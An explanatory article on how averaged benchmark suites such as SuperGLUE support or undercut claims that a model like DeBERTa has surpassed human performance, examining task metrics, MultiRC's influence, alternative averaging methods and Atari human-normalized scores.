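# Beating the human baseline on an averaged benchmark suite: what the claim means and where it misleads

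## What is being claimed when a model is said to beat the human baseline?

A benchmark suite is a fixed set of tasks, each with its own test questions, that researchers use to compare AI models. The makers of a suite usually average the task scores, and many also publish an average for people. When a model's average is higher than the human average, its developers often announce that it has passed human performance.

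In a well-known case, models beat the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English-language tasks. The first was a single DeBERTa model from Microsoft, which scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020 (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *DeBERTa*). A Google entry that combined the company's T5 and Meena models then scored 90.2, and a day later a DeBERTa ensemble, a group of trained models whose answers the team pooled, scored 90.3. Windows Central's *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* dates these two results to 5 and 6 January 2021.

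Microsoft (2021) announced the result under the headline "Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark". Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI" but acknowledged in the next sentence that the model was "by no means" at human-level understanding of language. This doesn't contradict the headline, which refers to an average score over eight tests rather than the ability to understand language, but a reader who sees only the headline can't know that.

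### Items, metrics and baselines

One of SuperGLUE's tasks, COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), tests reasoning about causes and effects. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the suite, gives this example. The premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the question asks for the cause, and the two choices are that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. An item is one such question and its expected answer, here that the sun was rising. The expected answers, also called gold labels, form the answer key. Scoring treats the key as correct for both people and models, even where an item is ambiguous or the key is wrong. The key to the test items is private, so a team downloads the questions and submits its model's answers for scoring. It can submit at most twice a day and six times a month.

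A metric is the rule that turns answers into a task score. COPA uses accuracy, the percentage of items answered correctly, so a model that picks the right alternative on 480 of the 500 test items scores 96. Other tasks use different metrics. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer agrees with the key. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and it is low if either share is low. Matthews correlation measures agreement with the key, with guessing scoring about 0 and a perfect record scoring 1. The suite's headline number is a macro-average, the mean of the task scores with every task counted equally, however many items it has.

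Developers first trained the models in these comparisons on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of the task they would be tested on. SuperGLUE supplies 400 training items for COPA and about 101,000 for ReCoRD, a reading task that draws on news articles. For their reference scores, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's model BERT for each task, so the 69.0 they report for BERT is an average over eight differently trained copies. The leaderboard's rules allowed other teams to do the same, so "the model" in a headline may be several models, each fine-tuned for a different task.

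The human baseline that a model is said to beat is the score that a suite's makers publish for people on the same tasks. SuperGLUE's baseline of 89.8 is also a macro-average. It averages a separate estimate for each task, and several of these come from crowdworkers, who answer items online for pay and usually have no special training. Wang and colleagues mark the whole row of human scores as an estimate.

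### From GLUE to SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE was created because an earlier suite, GLUE, left models little room to improve. GLUE appeared in 2018 with nine tasks on single sentences and pairs of sentences. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 on it, and BERT scored 80.2. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated how much models could still improve by having crowdworkers answer a sample of the test items, and arrived at a human average of 87.1. They called this estimate conservative because the crowdworkers had learned each task from brief instructions and twenty examples. The best model's score was 83.9 when they wrote, on 24 May 2019. Thirteen days later Microsoft's MT-DNN reached 87.6, and the company reported that the model had surpassed the estimate for human performance "on the overall average score". By early July the top score was 88.4, and Wang and colleagues noted that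 the model with that score was above the human estimate on four of the nine tasks.

Several of the same researchers, including Nangia and Bowman, were by then working on GLUE's successor. They put out a public call for tasks that current systems could not solve but most college-educated English speakers could, and received about 30 proposals. They tested a BERT-based model and a group of people on the proposals that passed an initial screening, and dropped any task that was too hard for people without extensive training or too easy for the model. Two of the eight final tasks were the hardest ones from GLUE.

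Wang and colleagues kept tasks on which people did well and BERT did badly, so part of the gap between the two at launch came from the selection. People scored 89.8, while the best model the researchers trained scored 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be "challenging to close".

Other teams closed those gaps in about nineteen months on average. Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, told VentureBeat in January 2021 that there was no reason to think the suite could detect further progress beyond "a small remaining margin". Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Clark (2021), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 230*, called SuperGLUE "solved" and asked how anyone would know what additional progress meant once the benchmark had been saturated.

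Two months later the AI Index (2021), an annual survey from Stanford University that Clark co-directed, was more precise. It stated that "average performance across the entire suite has exceeded that of a human baseline", and that this did not mean AI systems had surpassed people on all SuperGLUE tasks. But the highlights at the front of the same survey mention "systems that obtain human level performance on SuperGLUE" without saying that the result is an average, which shows how easily a summary can lose the qualification.

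### Five claims in one headline

"Surpasses human performance" can suggest at least five things, each requiring different evidence: that the model's average score is higher than the human average, that it scores higher on every task, that it does better than most individuals, that it does better than the best experts, and that it has the ability the tasks are named after.

The leaderboard directly shows only that the model's average is higher than the human average. He et al. limit their claim to this in their abstract, where they write that DeBERTa surpasses people "in terms of macro-average score". That claim is true of the published numbers, whether or not the half-point lead is larger than the errors in the two figures.

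Scoring higher than humans on every task is a much stronger claim, and it is false for DeBERTa, which was ahead on three of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. No system could beat the published human scores on every SuperGLUE task, because they are a perfect 100 on COPA and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a task about what a pronoun refers to, and a model can at best tie on those two.

Whether a model does better than most individuals depends on how individual scores are spread around the human figure. Suppose that nine people score 95 on a test and a tenth, who misread the instructions, scores 40. Their mean is 89.5, so a model that scores 90 beats the mean but scores lower than nine of the ten people. The human figure can also understate how well a model compares with individuals. For most SuperGLUE tasks, it is based on a majority vote, in which the answer most annotators gave is scored as if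 it came from one person. The vote can be more accurate than any of the voters, so a model might score below it and still do better than each of them. The overall SuperGLUE human baseline of 89.8 is not any one person's score, because it combines results from separate groups of people on different tasks.

Beating the human baseline is even weaker evidence that a model beats experts. The SuperGLUE paper describes the people whom models had overtaken on GLUE as "non-expert humans", and expertise seems to have mattered on at least one GLUE task, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatical. The crowdworkers' majority vote scored 66.4 on that task (Matthews correlation times 100), while an earlier study with linguistics doctoral students reported 71.3. Nangia and Bowman attribute the difference to who was answering.

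In some other parts of AI, a claim to have beaten people has meant beating the best of them. IBM's Deep Blue played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and its Watson faced Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the strongest *Jeopardy!* players. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) draw this contrast in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* and complain that language researchers "often naively or vaguely" estimate the human baseline and then treat it as an established level to beat. An ordinary person is a sensible standard for many purposes, but "human performance" meant something different for Deep Blue than for DeBERTa, and the phrase alone does not show which standard is meant.

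A high score on a test of "commonsense reasoning" may not show that a model reasons with common sense. Microsoft noted that people are very good at using what they learned on old tasks to solve a new one with few or no demonstrations. A high score after fine-tuning on examples of the same task is weak evidence of that ability. Declerck and colleagues are more sceptical about the comparisons in general, and conclude that there was "no real evidence" for superhuman performance by the language models of 2023. They add, fairly, that without experiments under the right conditions, nobody could claim that people were still better either.

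### What a higher average guarantees

A higher average does not imply a higher score on every task. Suppose a suite has *n* tasks, and let *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ be the model's scores on them and *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ the human scores.

1. If the model's average is higher, then (*m*₁ − *h*₁) + … + (*m*ₙ − *h*ₙ) > 0.
2. If none of these differences were positive, their sum could not be positive, so the model leads on at least one task.

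Nothing stronger follows from the averages alone. The model may lead on all *n* tasks or on exactly one, provided that its leads add up to more than its shortfalls. Here is a suite of three tasks, with invented numbers:

| Task | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a passage | 92 | 99 | 93 |
| Judging grammar | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| Finding a cause | 94 | 91 | 95 |
| Average | 92 | 93 | 93 |

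Both models beat the human average by one point, so either developer could use Microsoft's headline. Model B beats people by one point on every task. Model A leads by seven points in reading but trails by one in grammar and three in finding causes, for a net lead of three points, or an average of one per task. Someone who needed grammar judged would do better with people than with Model A, but couldn't tell this from the averages.

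Likewise, if people have the higher average, they must lead on at least one task, but the model may lead on all the others. Models can therefore pass the human average without overtaking people on any additional task, as happened on SuperGLUE. Google's earlier T5 model averaged 89.3, half a point below people, and DeBERTa averaged 90.3. In the scores that He and colleagues list, both models were ahead of people on the same three tasks.

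## How is the SuperGLUE average calculated, and which tasks gave DeBERTa its lead?

SuperGLUE's eight tasks range from judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences to filling a gap in a sentence about a news article. They also differ in their metrics and test set sizes.

| Task | What the person or model has to do | Metric | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question that someone typed into Google, using a Wikipedia passage | Accuracy | 3,245 |
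| CB (CommitmentBank) | Decide whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open | Accuracy and F1 | 250 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier of two causes or effects | Accuracy | 500 |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false | F1 and exact match | 9,693 |
| ReCoRD | Pick the name missing from a sentence about a news article | F1 and exact match | 10,000 |
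| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Decide whether a short text implies a statement | Accuracy | 3,000 |
| WiC (Word-in-Context) | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | Accuracy | 1,400 |
| WSC (Winograd Schema Challenge) | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | Accuracy | 146 |

The sizes come from the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and two of them differ from those in Wang and colleagues' table. The table lists 300 test items for RTE, which looks like a missing zero, since Declerck and colleagues also count 3,000. It lists 1,800 answers for MultiRC, but this is more likely to be the number of questions. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018), which introduced MultiRC, reports an average of 5.44 suggested answers per question, so 1,800 questions would have about 9,800 answers.

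### What the metrics reward

In one of the MultiRC examples in the SuperGLUE paper, a girl called Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One friend is sick and can't come, but on the day all five turn up. The question is "Did Susan's sick friend recover?", and the answer key marks three of the five suggested answers as true: "Yes, she recovered", "Yes", and "Yes, she was at Susan's party".

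Suppose that a reader accepts "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes" but rejects the answer about the party, perhaps because people sometimes go to parties while they are ill. The same reader then takes another question, which has three suggested answers, one of them true, and judges all three correctly. The metrics give very different scores for this work:

- Accuracy is 87.5, because seven of the eight judgments agree with the key.
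- F1 is 85.7. All three answers that the reader accepted are true, so precision is 100%. The reader found three of the four true answers, so recall is 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 100 × 75 / (100 + 75).
- Exact match is 50, because the reader got every suggested answer right on only one of the two questions.

SuperGLUE scores MultiRC by F1 and exact match. F1 is calculated over all the suggested answers in the test set, so a question with eleven suggested answers affects it more than a question with three, while exact match counts every question once. F1 also ignores the false answers that a reader correctly rejects, so it is not the same as accuracy. Declerck and colleagues describe the human F1 of 81.8 on MultiRC as an error rate of 18.2%, but the share of wrong judgments could be higher or lower than that.

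F1 works differently on the other two tasks that use it. On CB, the scorer calculates a separate F1 for each of the three possible labels and averages them. Relatively few CB items have the neutral label, so a model that never used it could still have high accuracy, but its F1 would be lower. On ReCoRD, F1 measures how many words the answer shares with the expected name. If the missing name is "Bill Clinton", the wrong answer "Hillary Clinton" gets an F1 of 50 and an exact match of 0. When an article refers to the right person in several ways, any of them earns full credit.

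### From task scores to one number

The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight task scores. If a task has two metrics, its score is their average. Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion with which to weight the contributions of each task". Accuracy on BoolQ therefore makes up an eighth of the score, while exact match, one of MultiRC's two metrics, makes up a sixteenth.

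Because SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally, an item in a small task counts for much more than an item in a large one. One WSC item is worth about 0.09 points on the overall score, as much as 68 ReCoRD items. DeBERTa's 95.9 on WSC corresponds to 140 right answers out of 146, and its six mistakes took half a point off its overall score, as much as its entire lead over people. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) objects that the ordinary mean ignores such differences in size. But if every item counted equally, ReCoRD would supply about half of the overall score.

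The choice of tasks also acts as a kind of weighting. A reviewer of the SuperGLUE paper at NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, noted that the tasks would overlap in the abilities they tested and asked whether this bias in the overall metric had been considered. The reviewer was satisfied with the reply, but the overlap matters for DeBERTa because the three tasks on which it beat people, BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, all require reading a passage and answering a question about it. Together they make up three-eighths of the average.

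SuperGLUE also has two diagnostic sets, whose items don't count towards the official average. One consists of sentence pairs that experts wrote to test particular kinds of linguistic and general knowledge. The other, Winogender, tests for gender bias with pairs of items that differ only in whether a pronoun is male or female. One of its two metrics is the percentage of pairs on which a model gives the same answer both times. A model can score 100 on this metric by giving the same answer to every item, so it would fit poorly in an average of language abilities. According to the scores that Shavrina and Malykh list, people did better than DeBERTa on both diagnostic sets, so leaving them out helped the model.

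### DeBERTa's lead, task by task

The DeBERTa paper reports each metric and the overall averages for people and for the DeBERTa ensemble. The task scores, differences and alternative totals below are calculated from its table rather than published there. On MultiRC, for example, people had an F1 of 81.8 and an exact match of 51.9, which average to 66.85. DeBERTa had 88.2 and 63.7, which average to 75.95.

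| Task | People | DeBERTa | Difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 | +0.18 |
| CB | 97.35 | 96.65 | −0.7 | −0.09 |
| COPA | 100 | 98.4 | −1.6 | −0.20 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.95 | +9.1 | +1.14 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 | +0.35 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 | −0.05 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 77.5 | −2.5 | −0.31 |
| WSC | 100 | 95.9 | −4.1 | −0.51 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 | +0.5 | |

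DeBERTa beat the human baseline on three tasks by a total of 13.3 points and trailed it on the other five by a total of 9.3. That leaves a net lead of 4.0 points, or half a point per task across the eight tasks.

MultiRC supplies more than two-thirds of the 13.3 points. It adds about 1.1 points to DeBERTa's average relative to the human average, more than twice the final lead. Without MultiRC, DeBERTa would have lost, averaging 92.3 on the other seven tasks to people's 93.1. Removing any other single task would leave DeBERTa ahead. Without ReCoRD, where its lead over people is next largest, it would still win by 0.2 points.

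There is no reason to treat the seven-task average as the true result. A critic of the human baseline could just as well remove WSC, where people have a perfect score, which would increase DeBERTa's lead to 1.2 points. Removing tasks one at a time shows how much the result depends on each, and DeBERTa's lead depends on MultiRC.

The same was true of the other two systems that passed the human baseline that winter. Google's combination of T5 and Meena was ahead on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD and behind on the rest. Without MultiRC, people would have led it by 0.8 points. The single DeBERTa model's lead was even smaller, at 0.09 points before rounding, which is about what one WSC item adds to the average.

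The ensemble scored the same as the single model on five tasks and higher on CB, COPA and WiC. People still scored higher than the ensemble on those three, so the increase in the overall lead from 0.1 to 0.5 points came entirely from narrowing the gap on tasks where people were ahead.

### Why MultiRC counts for so much

MultiRC has the same official weight as every other task, but its human score is much lower. A model can beat the human score by at most the distance between that score and 100, which is zero on COPA and WSC, 2.65 points on CB and 33.15 on MultiRC. These maximum leads add up to 81.7 points across the eight tasks, and MultiRC accounts for about 40% of that total. WiC accounts for another 20 points, but DeBERTa scored below people there.

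Exact match is the main reason for the low score. Suppose a question has five suggested answers, the median in MultiRC, and mistakes are independent. Someone who judges 90% of suggested answers correctly will get all five right on 59% of questions (0.9⁵). Someone who judges 95% correctly will do so on 77%, so a five-point gap on single answers becomes an 18-point gap in exact match. Real mistakes are not independent, since a reader who misunderstands a paragraph may get several answers wrong at once, which weakens the effect. It is still visible in the published scores, where DeBERTa leads people by 6.4 points in F1 and 11.8 in exact match. The exact-match gap alone adds 0.74 points to the average, which is more than DeBERTa's whole lead.

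The design of the questions makes it even harder to judge every answer correctly. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately left the number of true answers open so that nobody could find them by elimination. The University of Pennsylvania's *MultiRC* website has an example with eleven suggested answers to what children learn by playing games and sports, including "They learn about the world". The paragraph mentions a child learning about the world through play, but she is playing in the sand, which may not count as games and sports. A reader who disagrees with the key on this answer gets no exact-match credit for the question, even if the other ten judgments are right.

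Some MultiRC questions are faulty. *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020), which introduced Bort, a smaller model derived from BERT, reports many typos in the dataset, along with questions unrelated to the text and answers that were ambiguous or incomplete. One question it quotes is "After the Irish kings united, when did was Irish held in Dublin?" Such flaws can lower both model and human scores. However, a fine-tuned model has the advantage of training on some 27,000 suggested answers labelled in the same way, and it may learn how strict the answer key tends to be about borderline cases.

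*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) raised a similar suspicion. Its model, T5, scored well above people on MultiRC and ReCoRD, which the paper took as a sign that the metrics for these tasks "may be biased towards machine-made predictions".

The scores of weaker models also suggest that the human score on MultiRC is unusually easy to beat. RoBERTa averaged 84.6 overall and trailed people on seven tasks, but it beat them on MultiRC in both F1 and exact match. Bort also beat people on both metrics, even though it scored below 50 on ReCoRD, where people scored above 91. Its developers thought their ReCoRD setup might be partly responsible, so that score doesn't prove that Bort is bad at reading comprehension. Still, it would be surprising if both models understood paragraphs better than people while falling so far behind them on other tasks.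 It seems more likely that the human score, which comes from four people's combined answers, is lower than attentive readers could achieve, or that the answer key rewards habits that models pick up in training.

The nine-point gap also calls for caution because people and DeBERTa didn't answer quite the same questions. Wang and colleagues note that the human scores on MultiRC come from a subset of the SuperGLUE test set, which combines two batches of questions that the University of Pennsylvania released in spring 2018 and spring 2019. The gap is too large if the questions that only the models answered were easier than the rest, and too small if they were harder.

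Exact match explains only part of the result. If SuperGLUE had scored MultiRC by F1 alone, the DeBERTa ensemble would still have beaten people, by 91.8 to 91.7. The single model, which was the first system to pass the human baseline, would have lost by a quarter of a point. Under the actual rules, people would have tied with the ensemble if their exact match on MultiRC had been 59.9 instead of 51.9, with every other score unchanged.

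## Would another way of averaging have named a different winner?

Most of the common alternatives would still have put DeBERTa ahead of humans, often by more than the official half point. Humans come out ahead when the score counts the tasks each side won, limits how much a single large lead can contribute, or includes the diagnostic sets in the average.

### Other averages of the same eight tasks

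Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the scores on *n* tasks. The official SuperGLUE score is their arithmetic mean, (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*. These are the main alternatives:

- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the *n*-th root, ⁿ√(*x*₁ × … × *x*ₙ).
- The harmonic mean is *n* / (1/*x*₁ + … + 1/*x*ₙ).
- The median is the middle score when the scores are in order, or the mean of the two middle scores when *n* is even.
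- An item-weighted average counts each task in proportion to its number of items. If the tasks have *k*₁, …, *k*ₙ items, it is (*k*₁*x*₁ + … + *k*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*k*₁ + … + *k*ₙ).
- A human-relative score is the model's score on a task divided by the human baseline, *m*ᵢ / *h*ᵢ, so 100% means equal to the baseline. The ratios for the separate tasks then need an average of their own, such as a mean or a median.

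Applied to the eight task scores of people and the DeBERTa ensemble, they give these results:

| Average | People | DeBERTa | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (official) | 89.8 | 90.3 | DeBERTa |
| Geometric mean | 89.1 | 89.9 | DeBERTa |
| Harmonic mean | 88.3 | 89.5 | DeBERTa |
| Median task score | 92.55 | 93.75 | DeBERTa |
| Item-weighted average | 88.8 | 90.9 | DeBERTa |
| Mean human-relative score | 100% | 101.0% | DeBERTa |
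| Median human-relative score | 100% | 99.4% | People |

The geometric and harmonic means increase DeBERTa's lead because they are more sensitive to low scores. People scored 66.85 on MultiRC, where DeBERTa had its largest lead, and 100 on COPA. A point on MultiRC therefore counts about 1.5 times as much as a point on COPA in the human geometric mean, and about 2.2 times as much in the harmonic mean. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) suggests using the geometric mean to reduce the influence of tasks that leave more room for improvement, but in this comparison it increases their influence.

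Weighting each task by its number of items gives DeBERTa a lead of 2.1 points over the human baseline if MultiRC has 1,800 questions and RTE has 3,000 items. The lead is 2.5 points if RTE has only 300 items, as the SuperGLUE paper lists, and 4.1 points if each of MultiRC's 9,693 suggested answers counts as an item. This average depends less on MultiRC than the official one does. Without MultiRC, DeBERTa would still lead, by 1.4 points, because more than half of the remaining items would come from ReCoRD, and DeBERTa also beat the baseline on that task.

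The two medians disagree because each depends on just two tasks, and the pairs differ. For both people and DeBERTa, the two middle scores come from ReCoRD and RTE. DeBERTa's lead on ReCoRD is larger than its shortfall on RTE, so its median score is higher. The two middle ratios come from CB and RTE, and people were slightly ahead on both, so the median ratio favors people.

Dehghani and colleagues also describe methods that use only rankings. One ranks the competitors on each task and averages the ranks. With two competitors, this is the same as counting wins, and people win five tasks to three. Another version counts scores in the same one-point band as a tie, which makes RTE a draw and leaves people ahead four to three. These methods stop MultiRC from deciding the result, but they do so by giving DeBERTa's nine-point lead there the same weight as its 0.7-point shortfall on CB.

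### The claim that people were still ahead

Shavrina and Malykh re-ranked the May 2021 SuperGLUE leaderboard by geometric and harmonic means and reported that humans came first. Their geometric means are 88.7 for humans and 87.6 for DeBERTa. They attributed the new order to the averaging method and concluded that "human level on SuperGLUE is still not reached".

However, these means cover ten scores, from the eight official tasks and the two diagnostic sets. The arithmetic means that Shavrina and Malykh print beside them, 89.8 and 90.3, cover only the eight tasks. Calculating both kinds of mean from the same scores separates the effect of the averaging method from the effect of the extra scores.

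| Scores included | People, arithmetic | DeBERTa, arithmetic | People, geometric | DeBERTa, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight official tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Eight tasks and Winogender | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| Eight tasks and the expert-written diagnostic set | 88.3 | 87.7 | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| All ten | 89.4 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 87.6 |

DeBERTa has the higher arithmetic and geometric means on the eight official tasks, but people have the higher means once the expert-written set and Winogender are added. The extra scores therefore caused the reversal. People led by 9.9 points on the expert-written set and by about 6 on Winogender. Each lead is larger than DeBERTa's combined lead of 4.0 points over the eight official tasks, so adding either score alone puts people ahead by the arithmetic mean. The two means disagree only when Winogender alone is added, in which case the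 geometric mean still puts DeBERTa first.

Shavrina and Malykh's figures support the same conclusion. They list total points of 894.4 for people and 882.55 for DeBERTa, and dividing each total by ten gives the arithmetic means in the last row of the table.

Their conclusion could still be right because of what SuperGLUE should test, rather than how it averages the scores. One could reasonably argue that the expert-written set, unlike Winogender, belongs in an average of language abilities. With that set included, people win whichever mean is used.

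The re-ranking of GLUE has a more serious problem. Using the geometric mean moved people from sixteenth place to first, with 86.9 to DeBERTa's 86.2. The ten scores for people in Shavrina and Malykh's appendix do have a geometric mean of 86.9, but DeBERTa's scores in the same ten columns have a geometric mean of 90.5, not the published 86.2.

An eleventh DeBERTa score of about 53 would explain the difference. Including 53.2 with its other ten scores reproduces both the published geometric and harmonic means, so a coincidence is unlikely. The extra score is probably from GLUE's diagnostic set, for which the human row has no entry, so it would lower only DeBERTa's mean.

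Another part of the appendix divides the models' GLUE scores by the human scores, which gives DeBERTa a geometric mean of 1.004 times the human level. This ratio is consistent with a comparison over eleven columns in which people score 76.6 on the diagnostic set, the same as their score on SuperGLUE's expert-written set. The harmonic mean in that comparison is 0.995, slightly in people's favour. On the ten columns with scores for both DeBERTa and people, DeBERTa leads by about four points on either mean. The claim that people lead on GLUE under the geometric mean therefore seems to be a mistake.

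### Arguments for and against the geometric mean

The case for the geometric mean comes from tests of computer speed. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that people reach wrong conclusions when they take the arithmetic mean of normalized results, which are results divided by a reference machine's.

The textbook passage *Choosing the Right Mean* gives an example with two computers. Suppose one program takes ten times as long on computer B as on computer A, and another takes a tenth as long. Relative to A, B's running times are 10 and 0.1, which have an arithmetic mean of 5.05, so B looks about five times slower. Relative to B, A's times are 0.1 and 10, so A looks about five times slower. The geometric mean is 1 whichever computer is the reference.

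The same thing can happen with test scores. If people score 50 and 90 on two tasks and a model scores 60 and 76, the model averages 102.2% of the human scores, but people average 100.9% of the model's. Each is ahead when the other is the reference. The geometric mean avoids this because the geometric mean of the ratios *m*ᵢ / *h*ᵢ equals the model's geometric mean score divided by the human one. For the same reason, the human scores cancel out in a comparison of two models. With an arithmetic mean of ratios, correcting the human baseline could change which model ranks higher.

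This is a good reason not to take the arithmetic mean of human-relative scores, but SuperGLUE's official average doesn't divide by a reference. Its task scores already have a maximum of 100. For tasks scored by accuracy, the arithmetic mean is also the chance of a right answer on a random item from a randomly chosen task, while the geometric mean has no such interpretation.

The geometric mean does not always measure what users care about either. Suppose the two programs take 1 and 1,000 seconds on computer A, and 10 and 100 seconds on computer B. The geometric means are equal, but B finishes both programs in 110 seconds while A takes 1,001.

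The geometric mean can also produce a different winner when applied to error rates instead of scores. According to the published baseline, people made no errors on COPA or WSC, so the geometric mean of their eight error rates is zero. No model could beat that, however badly people did on the other six tasks. The arithmetic mean gives the same order for scores and error rates.

A single score of zero makes the geometric mean of all the scores zero. Matthews correlation, which GLUE uses for grammar judgments and SuperGLUE for its expert-written diagnostic set, can even be negative. Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge that some means cannot handle such values.

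### Human-relative scores in Atari games

Human-relative scores are most useful when tasks have no common scale. Reinforcement learning researchers train programs, called agents, to learn from rewards by trial and error, and often test them on a suite of 57 Atari games. A good score is a few dozen points in one game and tens of thousands in another, so a plain average would depend mostly on the games that award the most points.

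To put the games on one scale, researchers use the human-normalized score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score comes from a program that presses buttons at random. A human-normalized score of 0% means the agent did no better than this program, and 100% means it equalled the human player. In the game Assault, for example, *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists 222.4 points for random play, 742 for the human and 29,091 for the paper's agent. The agent's human-normalized score is (29,091 − 222.4) / (742 − 222.4), or about 5,560%.

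An agent that did this well on Assault and played the other 56 games at random would have a mean score of 97% of human performance and a median of 0.

Such extreme scores are common in games where the human score is close to the random one. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the reference scores that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, and lists 12.1 points for the human in Boxing and 0.1 for random play. Each point therefore adds about 8 percentage points to an agent's normalized score. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Boxing, Breakout and Krull as games that can inflate the mean in this way.

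Researchers do not describe the human reference consistently. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) call it an "average human" in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) refers to "professional human game testers". *GDI* (2021) says that the baseline is far below the best human players, and that calling a higher score superhuman is therefore misleading.

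Agarwal and colleagues found two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, with normalized scores above 5,000% on the game James Bond. That one result adds more than 90 percentage points to each agent's average over 55 games. The median avoids this problem, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median.

As a compromise, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all training runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A few enormous scores would hardly affect it, but many very low scores would lower it.

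The choice of average can reverse a comparison between agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compares the agent IMPALA with a variant, IMPALA-Macro, over 56 games. The variant has the higher mean, 1,801% to 1,655%, but the lower interquartile mean, 269% to 317%. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure, so random variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the reversal. The variant seems to gain more from its best games than IMPALA does, and less from those in the middle.

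Another solution is to cap each game's score at the human level. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a version that counts scores above 100% as 100% and scores below zero as zero. An agent then averages 100% only if it at least matches the human on every game. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a closely related measure, the optimality gap, which adds up only the shortfalls from a target such as human performance. They found that recent agents tended to beat older ones on the median and interquartile mean, but seemed to do worse on games where agents were still below human level.

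DeBERTa's human-relative scores on SuperGLUE run from 96% on WSC to 114% on MultiRC, with no outlier on the scale of James Bond. But its overall lead is so small that limiting the influence of MultiRC reverses it. The interquartile mean of the eight ratios, which averages the middle four, is 99.7%. The capped mean is 98.8%, but that measure cannot exceed 100%, so it can show how far a model is from matching people on every task but not that the model has beaten them.

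The Atari formula also subtracts the score that random play achieves. A simple ratio to the human score doesn't, so it can make a model look closer to human performance than it is. On WiC, where each question has two possible answers, guessing would score about 50. DeBERTa's 77.5 is 97% of the human score of 80, but only 92% after subtracting 50 from both.

### The AI Index chart

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a later edition of the survey that covered SuperGLUE in 2021, charts progress on eleven benchmarks by plotting the best model's score each year as a percentage of the human baseline. On this scale, DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score would be 100.6%.

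The human baseline limits how far a line can rise above 100%. If the maximum score on a test is 100 and people score *h*, the highest possible human-relative score is 100/*h*. A baseline of 95 limits it to about 105%, and SuperGLUE's baseline of 89.8 limits it to about 111%. A model whose line levels off slightly above 100% may therefore have almost no errors left to correct, even though the chart makes it look only a little better than people.

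The same percentage of the human baseline can also mean different things on different tests. OSWorld tests AI agents on computer tasks. Stanford HAI reports that the best accuracy reached 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of people, which implies a human baseline of about 72%. A model at 105% of that baseline would still fail about a quarter of the tasks, while a model at 105% on a test where people score 95% would be almost perfect.

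The chart's line for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, is particularly easy to misread. Stanford HAI states that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025, which could suggest that models were solving nearly every problem. Later in the same chapter, the best result as of February 2026 is 76.8% of problems solved, in a comparison that ran every model in the same agent setup.

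The two figures are compatible if the first is a percentage of the human baseline. The baseline would then be about 77%, or higher if the chart used better results from other setups. Stanford HAI explains the scaling beside the chart but does not give the human score for SWE-bench Verified there. Without that score, a reader can't convert the percentage back into a share of problems solved or judge whether the comparison with people is fair.

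### Choosing different tasks

The effect of the two diagnostic sets on SuperGLUE is one example of how the choice of tasks can change a ranking. Dehghani and colleagues took more than 55 models with scores on all eight SuperGLUE tasks and ranked them by their mean on every possible combination of tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three or top five models.

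Repeating the exercise with DeBERTa and people gives DeBERTa the higher mean on 42 of the 70 four-task suites and people the higher mean on the other 28. MultiRC explains most of this split, since DeBERTa wins on all 35 suites that include it and on only seven of the 35 that don't.

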